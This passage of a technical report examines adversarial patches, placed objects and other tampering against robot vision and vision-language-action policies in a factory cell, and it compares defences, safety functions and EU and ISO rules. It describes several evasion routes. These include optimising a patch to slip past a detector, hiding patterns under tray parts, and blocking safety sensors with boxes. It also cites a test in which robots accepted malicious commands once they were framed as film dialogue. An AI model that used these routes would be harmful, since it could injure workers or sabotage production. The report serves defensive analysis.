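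| Disturbance removed after | Computed patch | Errors in one fixed direction | Errors in random directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 chunk (0.4 s) | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 chunks (0.8 s) | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 chunks (2 s) | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

After two seconds of exposure to the computed patch, the robot recovered in little more than a third of runs. Other errors of the same size did much less damage, even when they all pointed the same way, so simple drift explains only a small part of the result. The patch's errors pointed in similar directions from one chunk to the next, but Wu and colleagues have not identified what else made the resulting positions so hard to recover from.

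With more time, the robot might have completed some of the failed runs, since no object left the workspace and every failed run ended because it ran out of steps. However, the robot also touched the scene for longer, an average of 8.9 steps compared with 0.5 in undisturbed runs. In a real cell, that contact could break something before the robot recovered.

Intervening early in an attack was much more effective than intervening late. The researchers trained a version of the policy to cope with patched images and switched to it during an attack, leaving the patch in view. It completed 47.4% of the long tasks when they switched after one action chunk and 20.5% after five, compared with 7.7% without the switch. Each figure rests on only 26 starting situations, and conventional training on patched images worked about as well, so the effect of delay is the more important finding. Even if a system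 recognises an attack correctly, taking two seconds to do so may be too slow to save the task.

All of this took place in simulation, with patches fixed in one place in the image. A printed sheet would sometimes leave the wrist camera's view, which might give the policy more chances to recover.

Errors seem more likely to build up over long tasks, even when the disturbance is not an adversarial patch. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested the π0 model and found that it was more vulnerable to disturbed actions on long tasks, and that its mistakes in following disturbed instructions accumulated.

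### Signs at each stage

Most of these failures leave some trace, although ordinary faults can leave the same ones.

| Stage | Typical failure | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box on the wrong object, or no box | The reported number of parts changes when nobody has touched the tray |
| Distance and pose | The part appears too low, too high or to one side | Its calculated size or height is impossible |
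| Filtering | The filter keeps a false starting position and rejects true readings | A long run of rejected readings that agree with one another |
| Planning | A valid path to a false target, or an unnecessary detour | The path looks wrong when drawn over an image from another camera |
| Control | The arm accurately reaches the wrong place | Joint errors near zero, followed by a failed grip |
| Visual correction | The arm settles beside the part | The measured error reaches zero, but the fingers close on nothing |
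| Commitment | The scene changes after the last update | Images from just before and after the grip don't match |
| Gripping | A finger lands on the part, or the gripper holds the wrong one | Early contact force, or an unexpected finger gap or weight |
| Placing | A good grip ends at the wrong box | The contents of the box don't match the robot's count |
| VLA control | Wrong actions build up over many steps | Repeated corrections, unexpected contact or an unusually long run |

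## Which protections detect or withstand a manipulated scene?

Some protections repair the camera image or train the robot's model to ignore a pattern. Others compare the image with separate evidence, such as a depth reading, or restrict what people can bring into view. Researchers have measured the first group in some detail, though almost entirely in simulation. The second group is probably more useful for the bracket cell, because some of those protections also detect ordinary objects and moved markers.

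### Finding a patch and covering it

A removal defence looks for a suspicious region in each image, covers it and passes the altered image to the robot's model. PAD and APEX find the region with the help of a separate image-segmentation network. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the VLA's own attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image. Both a patch and the gripper tend to hold that attention for a long time, so the software calculates from the joint sensors where the arm appears in the image and discounts attention there. Many computed patches resemble a robot arm, but attention to them is discounted only if they lie where the real arm is.

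The software then tries nine ways of covering or blurring each suspicious region. It favours edits that draw the model's attention away from the region and make the next action less uncertain. It also requires a different kind of edit to leave the model's attention to the rest of the scene much the same. If no edit qualifies, the image goes through unchanged. An accepted edit normally stays in place for 20 control steps.

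In 240 simulated runs with a patch in view, OpenVLA never succeeded without a defence. It succeeded in 53% of runs with RECLAIM and 41% with PAD. When Zhu and colleagues made the software choose its edit again at every step, success fell to 4%, so the defence depends heavily on keeping the same edit over multiple steps. They also report that the defended robot completed 95% of the tasks at least once, but it had six attempts at each. With another VLA, NORA, the defence raised success only from 37% to 40%.

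With no patch in view, the defence barely changed OpenVLA's average success, which went from 68.8% to 67.5%. Success on long tasks fell from 50% to 30%, though this could be chance, with only 20 runs each with and without the defence. The drop with a plain grey square in view is more worrying. In 60 runs of the long tasks, success fell from 53% without the defence to 28% with it. The grey square had done no harm by itself, so the defence was probably covering something the robot needed. A working cell will contain many more harmless objects than attacks, so this drop in success could outweigh the benefit.

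Defences also slow the robot down. OpenVLA took 265 milliseconds per control step without a defence and an average of 549 with RECLAIM, compared with 2.4 seconds for PAD and 6.3 for APEX. Most RECLAIM steps take about 263 milliseconds, but every 20 steps it runs a full search that takes nearly 5.9 seconds. A simulation can be paused during the search, but a real arm would have to stand still or continue with an old choice. In the recovery tests by Wu and colleagues, two seconds under a patch ruined most long tasks.

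### Training on patched images

Adversarial training exposes a model to patched images until it responds much as it would without the patch. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) applied it to OpenVLA's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. They computed new patches throughout training and taught the encoder to produce nearly the same numbers for a patched image as the original encoder had produced for the clean one.

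The hardened model completed 73.3% of clean simulated tasks, compared with 74.7% before this training. Under three kinds of computed patch, success rose from 0–3% to 22–39%, but long tasks still failed in 87–97% of runs. With random patches, success rose from 53% to 73%, almost the same as in a clean scene. A plant might therefore find the training worthwhile for ordinary clutter, even if a skilled attacker can still stop the robot most of the time.

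When Wu and colleagues trained with ordinary changes to the images' colour and light, success on long tasks under attack stayed at 7.7%. Training on patched images raised it to nearly half if the hardened policy took over early in the attack, and raised success on a set of shorter tasks from 21% to between 85% and 88%. Success without a patch remained at 90% or more. They tested with new patches, but made them with the same attack method as the training patches. They also used only starting situations from which the original policy could recover once the patch was gone.

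This protection adds no delay while the robot works. However, the plant has to repeat the training whenever it changes the model, and the training may not protect against unfamiliar kinds of patterns.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every patch up to a stated size. The approach began with image classifiers. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, masks different parts of an image in turn, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks, no patch within the size limit can change the final answer. Among later methods, PatchCURE adjusted the balance between accuracy and computing time, CertMask reduced the number of masks, and PatchDEMUX handled images with several labels.

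Labels either match or differ, but a robot's motions vary continuously, and covering any part of the image usually changes them slightly. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, therefore allow a tolerance. Their software covers one region with mask i and gets an action Aᵢ from the VLA. It then adds every second mask j in turn and gets the actions Aᵢⱼ. It certifies Aᵢ only if, for every j,

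d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ · Qᵢⱼ

Here d measures the difference between two actions, Qᵢⱼ is how much that pair of masks typically changes the action in clean scenes, and τ is a common threshold. The full rule adds a tiny constant to Qᵢⱼ. One of the second masks must hide the whole patch, so a certified action is always close to one that the patch couldn't have influenced.

The largest patch this covers depends on the masks. If each mask is M pixels wide and the next one starts s pixels further along, the limit is

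P = M − s + 1

Masks 75 pixels wide, placed 38 pixels apart, cover patches up to 38 pixels wide, the limit Lu and colleagues used in some of their tests. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for VLAs, 38 pixels is 17% of the width, and a square patch that wide fills about 3% of the area. The simulated patches of Wang and colleagues were 42 pixels wide, and those of Zhu, Xu and Wu and their colleagues were 50, so a 38-pixel certificate would cover none of them. Raising the limit lowered the success rates.

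The guarantee holds only if the patch fits within the size limit in every camera's image. A sheet that spans 38 pixels when the wrist camera is 50 cm away spans 76 at 25 cm, so the guarantee can fail as the arm approaches the part. The software can't measure an unknown patch, so it may still mark the run as certified after the patch exceeds the limit.

A certificate shows only that an action is close to what the model would do with part of the scene hidden. The model may already be wrong in that situation, so a certified action can still be wrong or unsafe. Lu and colleagues can guarantee that a task will succeed only by assuming that certified actions always complete it.

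In simulation, four vision-language-action models completed an average of 84% to 94% of tasks with the defence running and a patch in view. Between 62% and 94% of runs both succeeded and passed every check. The defence also worked against patterned objects, with average success of 70% to 95%.

The real-robot test used π0.5 on a Piper arm to pick up an object and put it down, with ten trials per condition. The arm succeeded nine times in a clean scene, four times with a printed patch, and six times with the patch and the defence. Three of those six runs passed every check. The difference between four and six successes could easily be due to chance.

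Lu and colleagues also calibrated the threshold so that up to half of all clean runs could fail a check. Their robot carries on with an uncertified action when this happens, but a plant that stopped the arm each time might interrupt up to half its runs with no attacker present.

Checking takes a lot of computation. With an 8 × 8 set of masks, the software needs at least 66 predictions to certify one action. Zhu and colleagues measured 265 milliseconds per prediction for OpenVLA. At that speed, running the predictions one after another would take about 17 seconds, though more hardware could run many of them at once.

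The table compares the success rates, in percent. A dash means that the main results don't include the figure.

| Defence and robot | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM, OpenVLA, simulation | 68.8 | 67.5 | 0 | 52.9 |
| RECLAIM, NORA, simulation | 61.3 | – | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| Hardened encoder, OpenVLA, simulation | 74.7 | 73.3 | 0 to 3 | 22 to 39 |
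| Recovery training, OpenVLA-OFT, long simulated tasks | 93.3 | 93.3 | 7.7 | 47.4 |
| CertVLA, four VLAs, simulation | – | – | – | 84 to 94 |
| CertVLA, π0.5, real arm | 90 | – | 40 | 60 |

The tests used different patches, placements and starting situations, so the last column doesn't rank the methods.

### Attackers who know the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. Against a removal defence, for example, the evaluators would look for a pattern p that keeps both parts of this sum low:

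L(p) + w · D(p)

L is low when the robot makes the error the attacker wants, D is low when the defence finds nothing suspicious, and w sets the balance between them. If a pattern exists that keeps both L and D low, the defence's success rate against ordinary patches overstates the protection it gives.

Zhu and colleagues measured RECLAIM's 53% using patches generated in advance, without regard to the defence, so the figure doesn't meet this test. A patch that drew less attention, or sat beside the arm where the defence discounts attention, might succeed more often. Wu and colleagues changed the patches between training and testing, but didn't design the new ones to defeat the hardened policy. Xu and colleagues came closer by computing patches against the encoder as it learned, but their description of the final tests doesn't make clear whether they also computed fresh patches against the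 finished encoder.

Lu and colleagues' proof for CertVLA holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, as long as the patch is within the size limit. It covers the actions in a run that passes the software's checks, but it doesn't guarantee how many runs will pass or that the measured success rates will hold. The software runs its checks on the attacked images, so a different patch could make more checks fail and push the robot back to uncertified actions.

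### Checking one sensor against another

A robot can also compare two measurements that an attacker would find hard to falsify together. Suppose the brackets are 20 mm high and the overhead camera also measures depth to within about 2 mm. The software can then reject any reported bracket that rises less than 10 mm above the surface under it, which rules out a printed picture. Conversely, if the depth image shows a dozen lumps in the tray but the detector reports no brackets, something may be suppressing the detections.

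This depth check takes little time, but it needs a depth camera lined up with the colour image. Polished parts can leave gaps in the depth data, and a part only 3 mm high would be hard to distinguish from paper. An attacker who knows about the check can use a solid block instead of a picture. The check is also little help against a patch that disrupts a vision-language-action (VLA) model, because a patterned sheet is expected to be flat and its depth reading looks normal.

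The fixed and wrist cameras can each measure a bracket's position relative to the robot's base. If their errors are independent, with standard deviations of 3 mm and 4 mm, the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 mm. An alarm triggered by a 20 mm difference would rarely go off by accident. It would detect the 30 mm error from a moved calibration marker, because the wrist camera gets its position from the joint sensors, not the marker. It would miss a printed bracket, which both cameras see in the same place. Viewing the scene from several angles weakens many flat patches, but the patterned bottle in *Beyond the Patch* kept much of its effect.

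If the extra look takes half a second per pick, it adds about 83 minutes over 10,000 picks. The plant could avoid most of that time by taking the extra look only when a part appears in an unusual place.

Giving a vision-language-action (VLA) model both camera images is not the same as checking them against each other. Xu and colleagues found that two models with a wrist camera failed less often under patch attacks than the single-camera OpenVLA, and suggest that the extra view may help. But the models also differed in other ways, and each camera had a separate patch. When Liu and colleagues put one pattern in view of both cameras, it disrupted every policy they tested.

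Models may also rely too heavily on one view. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation* (2026) tested 49 policies without an attacker. Their success rate fell by 33 percentage points when the target appeared 10 cm out of place in the wrist view, and by 56 points when the researchers masked that camera. To make the robot stop when its camera views conflict, the plant needs separate software to compare them.

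The gripper can protect the sorting step by measuring each part it holds. Suppose the large brackets are 50 mm wide, the small ones are 35 mm, and the gripper measures the gap between its fingers to within 1 mm. Before the gripper releases a bracket, the software can check that the gap matches the bracket size meant for the chosen box. This would keep small brackets out of the large box no matter what had misled the camera, and it adds no delay.

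### Comparing the cell with an approved image

The reference-image check suggested earlier for the bracket bench works best between jobs, when the arm is out of the way. With the overhead camera 0.8 m above the bench and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, even a 20 mm sticker spans 25 pixels. The software only has to detect that the bench has changed, not recognise the change as an attack, so the same check is also useful against a patterned sheet, a printed note, a plain box or a moved marker.

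Changes in light are the main source of false alarms. Comparing depth images avoids most of them but misses anything as thin as paper, so the plant needs to compare colour images as well. The plant also has to decide how to update the reference image. If the software gradually adjusts it to follow the daylight, an object left on the bench long enough becomes part of the approved scene. Having a named person approve each new reference, and keeping the old images, would prevent that.

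The comparison has to ignore the inside of a full tray, because loose brackets lie differently each time. An attacker who knows this would put the pattern there, perhaps as a liner under the parts. The pattern that Liu and colleagues tested also did the most damage when it was under the object the robot had to handle. The plant can detect much of this tampering by checking the empty tray before each refill. This check would miss altered brackets and labels from a supplier, which need inspection on delivery.

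### Controlling what comes into view

Access control reduces the number of people who can place an object in front of the cameras. For the bracket cell, it could mean keeping visitors away from the bench, fixing the marker and tray liner in place, and recording who changes them. Deliveries could go into the plant's own trays, without the supplier's packaging. Most of these measures are cheap, but they do little to stop tampering by an employee whose job is to refill the tray. Requiring a second person for every change would help, but it would slow the work.

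The cameras may see more than the bench. The patch that made an SO-101 arm pick up a watch, for example, was on a wall. The plant can replace everything outside the bench with plain grey in the fixed camera's images before they reach the model, though a VLA might need training on such images. For the wrist camera, a blank screen behind the bench is simpler because the view keeps changing.

A plant can also redesign the objects it owns. In *Unadversarial Examples* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues computed patterns that make objects easier for a model to recognise, the opposite of the usual attack. They tested the patterns on standard image collections, in simulated robotics and on real objects. Such a pattern on the tray might help the detector find it in poor light. But an attacker could copy the pattern onto something else to create a convincing false tray, so the method is better suited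 to making recognition reliable than to proving that an object is genuine.

### The cost of false alarms

At 10,000 picks a day, a check that wrongly stops 0.1% of them causes

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

needless stops. If a worker needs three minutes to inspect the cell and restart it, the plant loses half an hour a day. Over 250 working days there would be 2,500 false alarms. If the plant suffered one real attack in that time, the genuine alarm would look like all the others, and by then the worker might be restarting the arm without looking.

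The error rate also has to be stated per pick rather than per image. Suppose the check has the same 0.1% error rate for each image and runs on 60 images per pick. If the errors were independent, about 5.8% of picks would trigger a false alarm, or roughly 580 a day. Errors in successive images tend to occur together, so the real number would be lower, but the per-image rate could still understate it.

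Combining checks involves a trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms. Suppose two independent checks each detect 95% of attacks and each cause ten false alarms a day. If either one can stop the arm, together they detect 99.75% of attacks and cause nearly 20 false alarms a day. If the arm stops only when both raise an alarm, false alarms fall to about one in 100 days, but detection falls to about 90%, and an attacker who knows the rule has to defeat only one check.

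After an alarm, the arm could pause above the tray and take two seconds to look from another angle before deciding whether to stop. If the plant had ten false alarms a day and the second look cleared nine of them, it would have one needless stop a day and lose about 20 seconds to the extra looks. The second look should rely on different evidence, such as depth, because the same detector may repeat its error.

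A defence that edits the image raises no alarms, but its errors still cause failed picks. RECLAIM's average success on clean scenes fell by 1.25 percentage points. The same drop in the bracket cell would mean another 125 failed picks a day.

### Matching protections to attacks

These ratings are based mostly on how each protection works, since few experiments cover the same attacks. The table leaves out access control, which works the same way against all five. Countering written instructions requires the separate defences for language-based planners.

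| Protection | Printed patch | Patterned solid object | Picture of a part | Moved marker | Plain box blocking the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removal | Partly | Uncertain | Unlikely | No | No |
| Certified masking | If small enough | If small enough | If small enough | No | No |
| Adversarial training | Partly | Only if training covered it | Unlikely | No | No |
| Colour against depth | If it hides or invents parts | If it hides parts | Yes | No | Reveals the box, not what is behind it |
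| Fixed against wrist camera | If it affects only one view | If it affects only one view | No | Yes | If the wrist camera can see behind it |
| Finger gap and weight | After a wrong grip | After a wrong grip | After an empty grip | After a failed grip | No |
| Approved reference image | Yes, outside the tray | Yes, outside the tray | Yes, outside the tray | Yes | Yes |

The image-level defences in the first three rows don't help against the plain box, because the camera has recorded it correctly. Removing the box from the image doesn't reveal what is behind it, and could make matters worse, because software that fills the gap from the surroundings may show empty bench where there is a box with a hand behind it. For a small box, masking's certificate compares the robot's action with what the model would do if it couldn't see the box, which is the wrong standard when the arm might hit the box.

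## What do robot safety functions and rules protect against?

Safety functions limit how fast the arm moves, how close it comes to people and how hard it presses, even when the task software is wrong about what is on the bench. They don't check whether the arm is holding the right part. Safety engineering has mostly dealt with accidents, but from January 2027 EU machinery law will also cover some malicious acts. The law probably covers an object placed to injure someone, but not one placed to spoil production.

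### Two kinds of sensing

In the bracket cell, the overhead camera provides task vision, which finds the brackets and determines what the arm does next. Safety-rated sensors detect a person or a contact so that the arm can slow down or stop. They must reach a stated level of reliability, check themselves for faults and stop the arm if they find one. A miss rate of one in a hundred may be good enough for sorting brackets but would be unacceptable for detecting people.

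The Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* lists four techniques that let people and robots work together. In one, the arm stands still under monitoring, and in another, a person guides it by hand. The other two matter more here because the arm moves by itself near people. Power and force limiting allows only gentle contact, while speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm before contact.

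These functions get their information from different places:

| Safety function | What it does | Usual source of information | Can a misleading view affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Halts the arm when someone presses a button | The button | No |
| Protective stop | Halts the arm automatically when a device detects a person or a fault | Gate switch, light curtain, laser scanner or 3D camera | Only if the device is optical |
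| Speed and position limits | Keep the arm below a set speed and within a set space | Joint sensors | No |
| Power and force limiting | Keeps the force of a contact low | Joint or force sensors | Not directly |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Keeps a minimum distance between people and the moving arm | Laser scanners or safety-rated cameras | Yes |

Part 2 of ISO 10218, the robot safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), explains that force limiting can be built into the robot, while other functions may come from a separate protective device. Separation monitoring needs such a device. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross describe external observer systems in the workcell as performing this monitoring.

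The bracket cell has no fence, so it probably relies on force limiting. A patch that misleads the overhead camera doesn't change the force limit, but the limit doesn't prevent contact. The UR10e's safety functions were active when its gripper struck people's hands.

A plant can weaken the separation between safety sensing and the task camera by connecting them, for example by letting the arm run faster whenever the task camera detects nobody at the bench. Anyone who can hide a person from that camera can then raise the arm's speed, so an assessor should check whether any safety setting depends on the camera's output.

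### How far away is far enough?

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work near people, gives the minimum distance between a person and a moving arm as

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose the system takes 0.1 s to react and the arm takes another 0.3 s to brake. A person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, and the arm moves towards her at 1 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
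|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers while the system reacts and the arm brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| Sr | Distance the arm covers while the system reacts | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | Distance the arm covers while braking steadily | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | Distance a body part can reach into the monitored zone before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
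| Zr | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.01 m |

The total is

S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.05 m

If the person comes closer than 1.05 m, the arm has to begin stopping. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, gives the same walking speed of 1.6 m/s for three-dimensional detection zones. It also notes that the 2025 revision of a related standard, ISO 13855, adds distance factors that depend on the application, so a real cell may need more space. ISO 10218-2:2025 now covers the separation distance in its own normative annex, which anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow.

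Now suppose somebody leaves a stack of boxes that hides 0.8 m of the person's path from the sensor. At 1.6 m/s she is out of sight for 0.5 s. If she would otherwise have triggered the stop as she went behind the boxes, detection comes half a second late, and in that time the gap shrinks by

(1.6 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.3 m

That is more than the whole margin. She and the arm would collide after about 0.4 s, before the sensor had detected her and while the arm was still at full speed. Slowing the arm would soften the impact but recover little of the distance, because she covers 0.8 m of the 1.3 m herself. To allow for the delay, the plant would have to increase the margin to 2.35 m, which is impractical at most benches.

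A laser scanner with a fixed protective zone normally stops the arm when anything enters that zone, so an attacker who puts boxes there halts the line but doesn't cause a collision. The danger is greater if an installer has set the system to ignore fixed objects, or if the boxes stand outside the zone but block the sensor's view of it. A safety system should treat space it can't see as possibly occupied, rather than keep an old "free" reading as some occupancy maps do.

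### Sensor error and deliberate deception

The uncertainty terms cover only ordinary measurement error, so they don't solve this problem. An engineer tests how far the sensor's readings stray from a person's true position and chooses Zd to cover that spread. But while the boxes hide the person, the sensor has no reading of her position, so Zd can't compensate. An attack that produces a false reading can also cause an error larger than Zd. If a mirror made her appear 0.5 m farther away than she was, the error would be ten times the 0.05 m allowance.

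A second sensor helps less against an attacker than against random faults. Suppose two sensors each miss a person approaching the robot once in 10,000 approaches. If they fail independently, both miss the same approach only once in 100 million. But an attacker may block both sensors with one stack of boxes, making them fail together.

The probability of harm is harder to estimate for an attack than for a component failure. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury or damage to health. An engineer can use tests and service records to estimate how often a brake fails, but has no similar records of how often people decide to block a sensor. Someone who succeeds once may also do it again.

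Physical tests can show whether a safety function works, but only under the conditions the tester includes. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) is a protocol that measures the gap left after the arm has fully stopped. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* uses a high-speed camera to test arms protected by 3D laser sensors. It validates a protective measure against one hazard already identified in the plant's risk assessment, so a tester who follows it may never try a blocked view unless the assessment lists that hazard.

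### What safety functions leave open

Speed and force limits exist to protect people, so a robot can do a good deal of damage while staying within them. If a false label sends small brackets to the large box, the arm may still move slowly, gently and well away from the worker, in which case no safety function would stop it. A robot finger could also ruin a painted part by pressing on it with a force that would be safe against a hand.

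The object a robot holds can make a gentle contact dangerous. Suppose the arm presses with 100 N, roughly the weight of 10 kg. Spread over a flat pad of 4 cm², that force produces a pressure of 25 N/cm². On a sharp edge 20 mm long and 0.1 mm wide, it produces 5,000 N/cm². A force limit chosen for a blunt bracket may not protect people if an attack on the robot's vision makes it pick up a blade instead.

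ISO includes the workpiece in its definition of a robot application, and contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The company that installs the cell therefore has to assess the parts the robot is meant to handle. An attacker can introduce a part that the assessment did not cover, for example by putting a sharpened bracket in a delivery.

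Some dangerous tasks don't involve contact. In *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), Fazl Barez, who studies AI governance at Oxford, gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt, flow rate and path are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Mixing dangerous chemicals, as in the RoboHarm tests, needs no unusual force either. A plant with such hazards has to check the identity of the materials separately or keep dangerous combinations out of the arm's reach.

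### What the standards and laws require

The main texts differ in their dates and in how well they fit an attack with a placed object.

| Text | Date and status | Does it cover a misleading object? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, parts 1 and 2 | Published February 2025, voluntary | Possibly, where it affects safety |
| IEC 62443 | Published in several parts, voluntary | Mostly a poor fit |
| EU Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Applies until the Regulation replaces it | Only through general safety duties |
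| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Probably, if it leads to a hazardous situation |
| AI requirements to be added to that Regulation | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Probably for high-risk systems, but the text is still to come |

ISO 10218 is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding, so there is no date by which every plant must comply. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, adds requirements for cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety" (ISO, 2025). Part 2, which covers the complete cell, has its own cybersecurity clause. Neither foreword mentions misleading objects. An attack that only makes a robot put brackets in the wrong box seems to fall outside the scope of part 1, because it threatens production but not safety.

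WSPS's *Safety Connection*, a training session from a Canadian workplace-safety organisation, lists cybersecurity threat assessments among the highlights of the new edition. A plant doing such an assessment could include markers, trays and camera lenses as well as network ports. This would take little extra effort, and the security team would discuss the risks with the people who know the workcell.

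IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems that assigns duties to plant operators, installers and equipment makers. It covers matters such as user accounts, software integrity and the division of a network into protected zones. Its four security levels address threats ranging from casual violations to attackers with extensive resources, so it accounts for intent, unlike an accident analysis. But its controls mainly protect devices, data and connections. It requires systems to validate their inputs, which usually means rejecting malformed or impossible values, but a genuine photograph of a deceptive sticker is neither malformed nor impossible. Physical access control is probably the most useful part of the series for protecting the bench.

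### The Machinery Regulation

Two passages of the Machinery Regulation concern deliberate interference. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, "Protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to protect the software and data on which a machine's compliance depends against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software, and a device connected to it must not create a hazardous situation.

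A sticker on the bench doesn't fit this section well, because it isn't a connected device and doesn't alter the robot's software. The camera accurately records a misleading scene, so it is hard to say that anyone has corrupted the image data. If a moved marker causes recalibration to store the wrong camera pose, that could count as corruption. The section would still apply only if the machine's compliance depends on that pose, which is unlikely in a cell that protects people through force limits.

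Section 1.2.1 is a better fit because it requires control systems to withstand external influences, intended or not, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that create a hazardous situation. A patch made to send a gripper into someone's hand is plausibly both an external influence and a malicious attempt. The Directive that the Regulation replaces also requires control systems to withstand external influences, but doesn't mention malice.

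The wording leaves several things open:

- **"Reasonably foreseeable"** could include attacks that researchers have published, but a manufacturer might reply that nobody has reported one in a working cell.
- **"Third parties"** clearly covers an outsider. It is less clear whether it covers an employee of the plant, because the Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include the term.
- **"A hazardous situation"** excludes an attack that only spoils products or stops the line.

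The duty also applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", so a small, slow arm might need less protection than a fast one. Because the Regulation doesn't apply yet, authorities haven't had to decide how these words apply to a sticker.

Another rule in the same section requires that no piece held by the machine fall or be ejected, which could cover some attacks regardless of intent. If a supplier alters a heavy bracket so that it slips from the gripper, the manufacturer may have to show that the cell could handle such a slip. This duty usually falls on the company that built the machine, but a plant that builds a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

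The records required by the Regulation may be of little help after an attack with a placed object. They have to show interventions in the software, and placing a sticker isn't one. Some learned safety systems must also allow the recording of safety-related decisions, with the data kept for a year. The stated purpose of this requirement is to demonstrate compliance to an authority, and it doesn't cover images from an ordinary task camera. A plant operator who wants evidence of a misleading object would have to keep those images voluntarily.

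### Learned systems and the EU AI Act

The Regulation also requires specific assessment procedures before sale for safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Control systems with such behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.

It is unclear which robots these rules cover. A network that keeps learning in the cell clearly has self-evolving behaviour, but many detectors stop learning before installation and may not qualify. The special assessment also concerns systems that perform safety functions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that only sorts brackets performs no safety function, though a wrong movement could still hurt someone.

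The EU AI Act, a separate law, places stricter duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, including some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products (Council of the European Union, 2026). The Council attributes the delay to late standards and unprepared national authorities.

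The amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. For just over 18 months before that date, the Regulation will apply but these requirements may not. During that time, a manufacturer can use approved standards written for the AI Act as evidence that a high-risk system meets the Machinery Regulation.

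The additions could address placed objects more directly than any current machinery rule. The Commission has to reflect the robustness and cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act, whose Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples"). An adversarial patch fits that description well, but a plain box that blocks the camera's view probably doesn't, because the model has made no mistake about what is in the image.

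Even then, the additions will cover only high-risk systems. The amended AI Act defines a safety component as one that serves a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The second criterion could be read to include a bracket detector, since an error might send the arm into someone's hand. But a component counts as high-risk only if the product also needs an assessment by an outside body, and an ordinary sorting cell probably doesn't.

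### Are the rules enough for learned controllers?

Barez writes that current laws in the UK, US and EU appear "completely unprepared" for robots that an attacker can talk into dangerous behaviour. In his tests, AI-controlled robots refused openly malicious commands but accepted similar ones framed as dialogue for a film. He argues that industrial safety standards assume engineers can map an arm's path and contain the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire, but that a robot running on a general-purpose model generates its plan as it operates.

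His tests used written prompts, not placed objects, and he worries mainly about homes, schools and hospitals. He proposes separating safety from the model's decisions, with zones around people that the arms can't enter and a physical brake that works when the AI fails. A well-designed industrial cell already has similar protections. His criticism applies more strongly to a plant that lets a learned model decide whether a person is in the way, or gives the arm tools and chemicals that are dangerous at any speed.

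Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* is more positive about the new ISO standard. The article describes the changes from the drafters' side and argues that explicit requirements give companies a common baseline for comparing safety. That is an improvement, but a clear baseline doesn't show that a robot can resist a deceptive object.

In a sponsored article for The Robot Report, VicOne argues that functional safety deals with failures and unexpected conditions, and that cybersecurity must add protection against deliberate manipulation. This basic distinction is sound, because a camera and a controller can work exactly as designed while the arm does the wrong thing. VicOne recommends testing the robot against such manipulation before deployment and monitoring it afterwards.

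Occupational safety bodies are cautious about the EU's new approach. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains that the change should spare manufacturers two assessments of the same AI component, but it expects the effect to depend on what the Commission writes. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KAN, Germany's commission for workplace safety and standards, describes the machinery change as a late amendment that long remained contentious.

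In the bracket cell, current safety functions probably protect reasonably well against a hard blow from the arm, provided they work independently of the task camera. Learned control makes it harder to predict which object the arm will pick up and where it will take it, and the force limit doesn't restrict either. The Commission could narrow that gap by requiring manufacturers to test learned task vision against deceptive objects whenever a wrong choice could injure someone, even if the vision system isn't officially a safety component.
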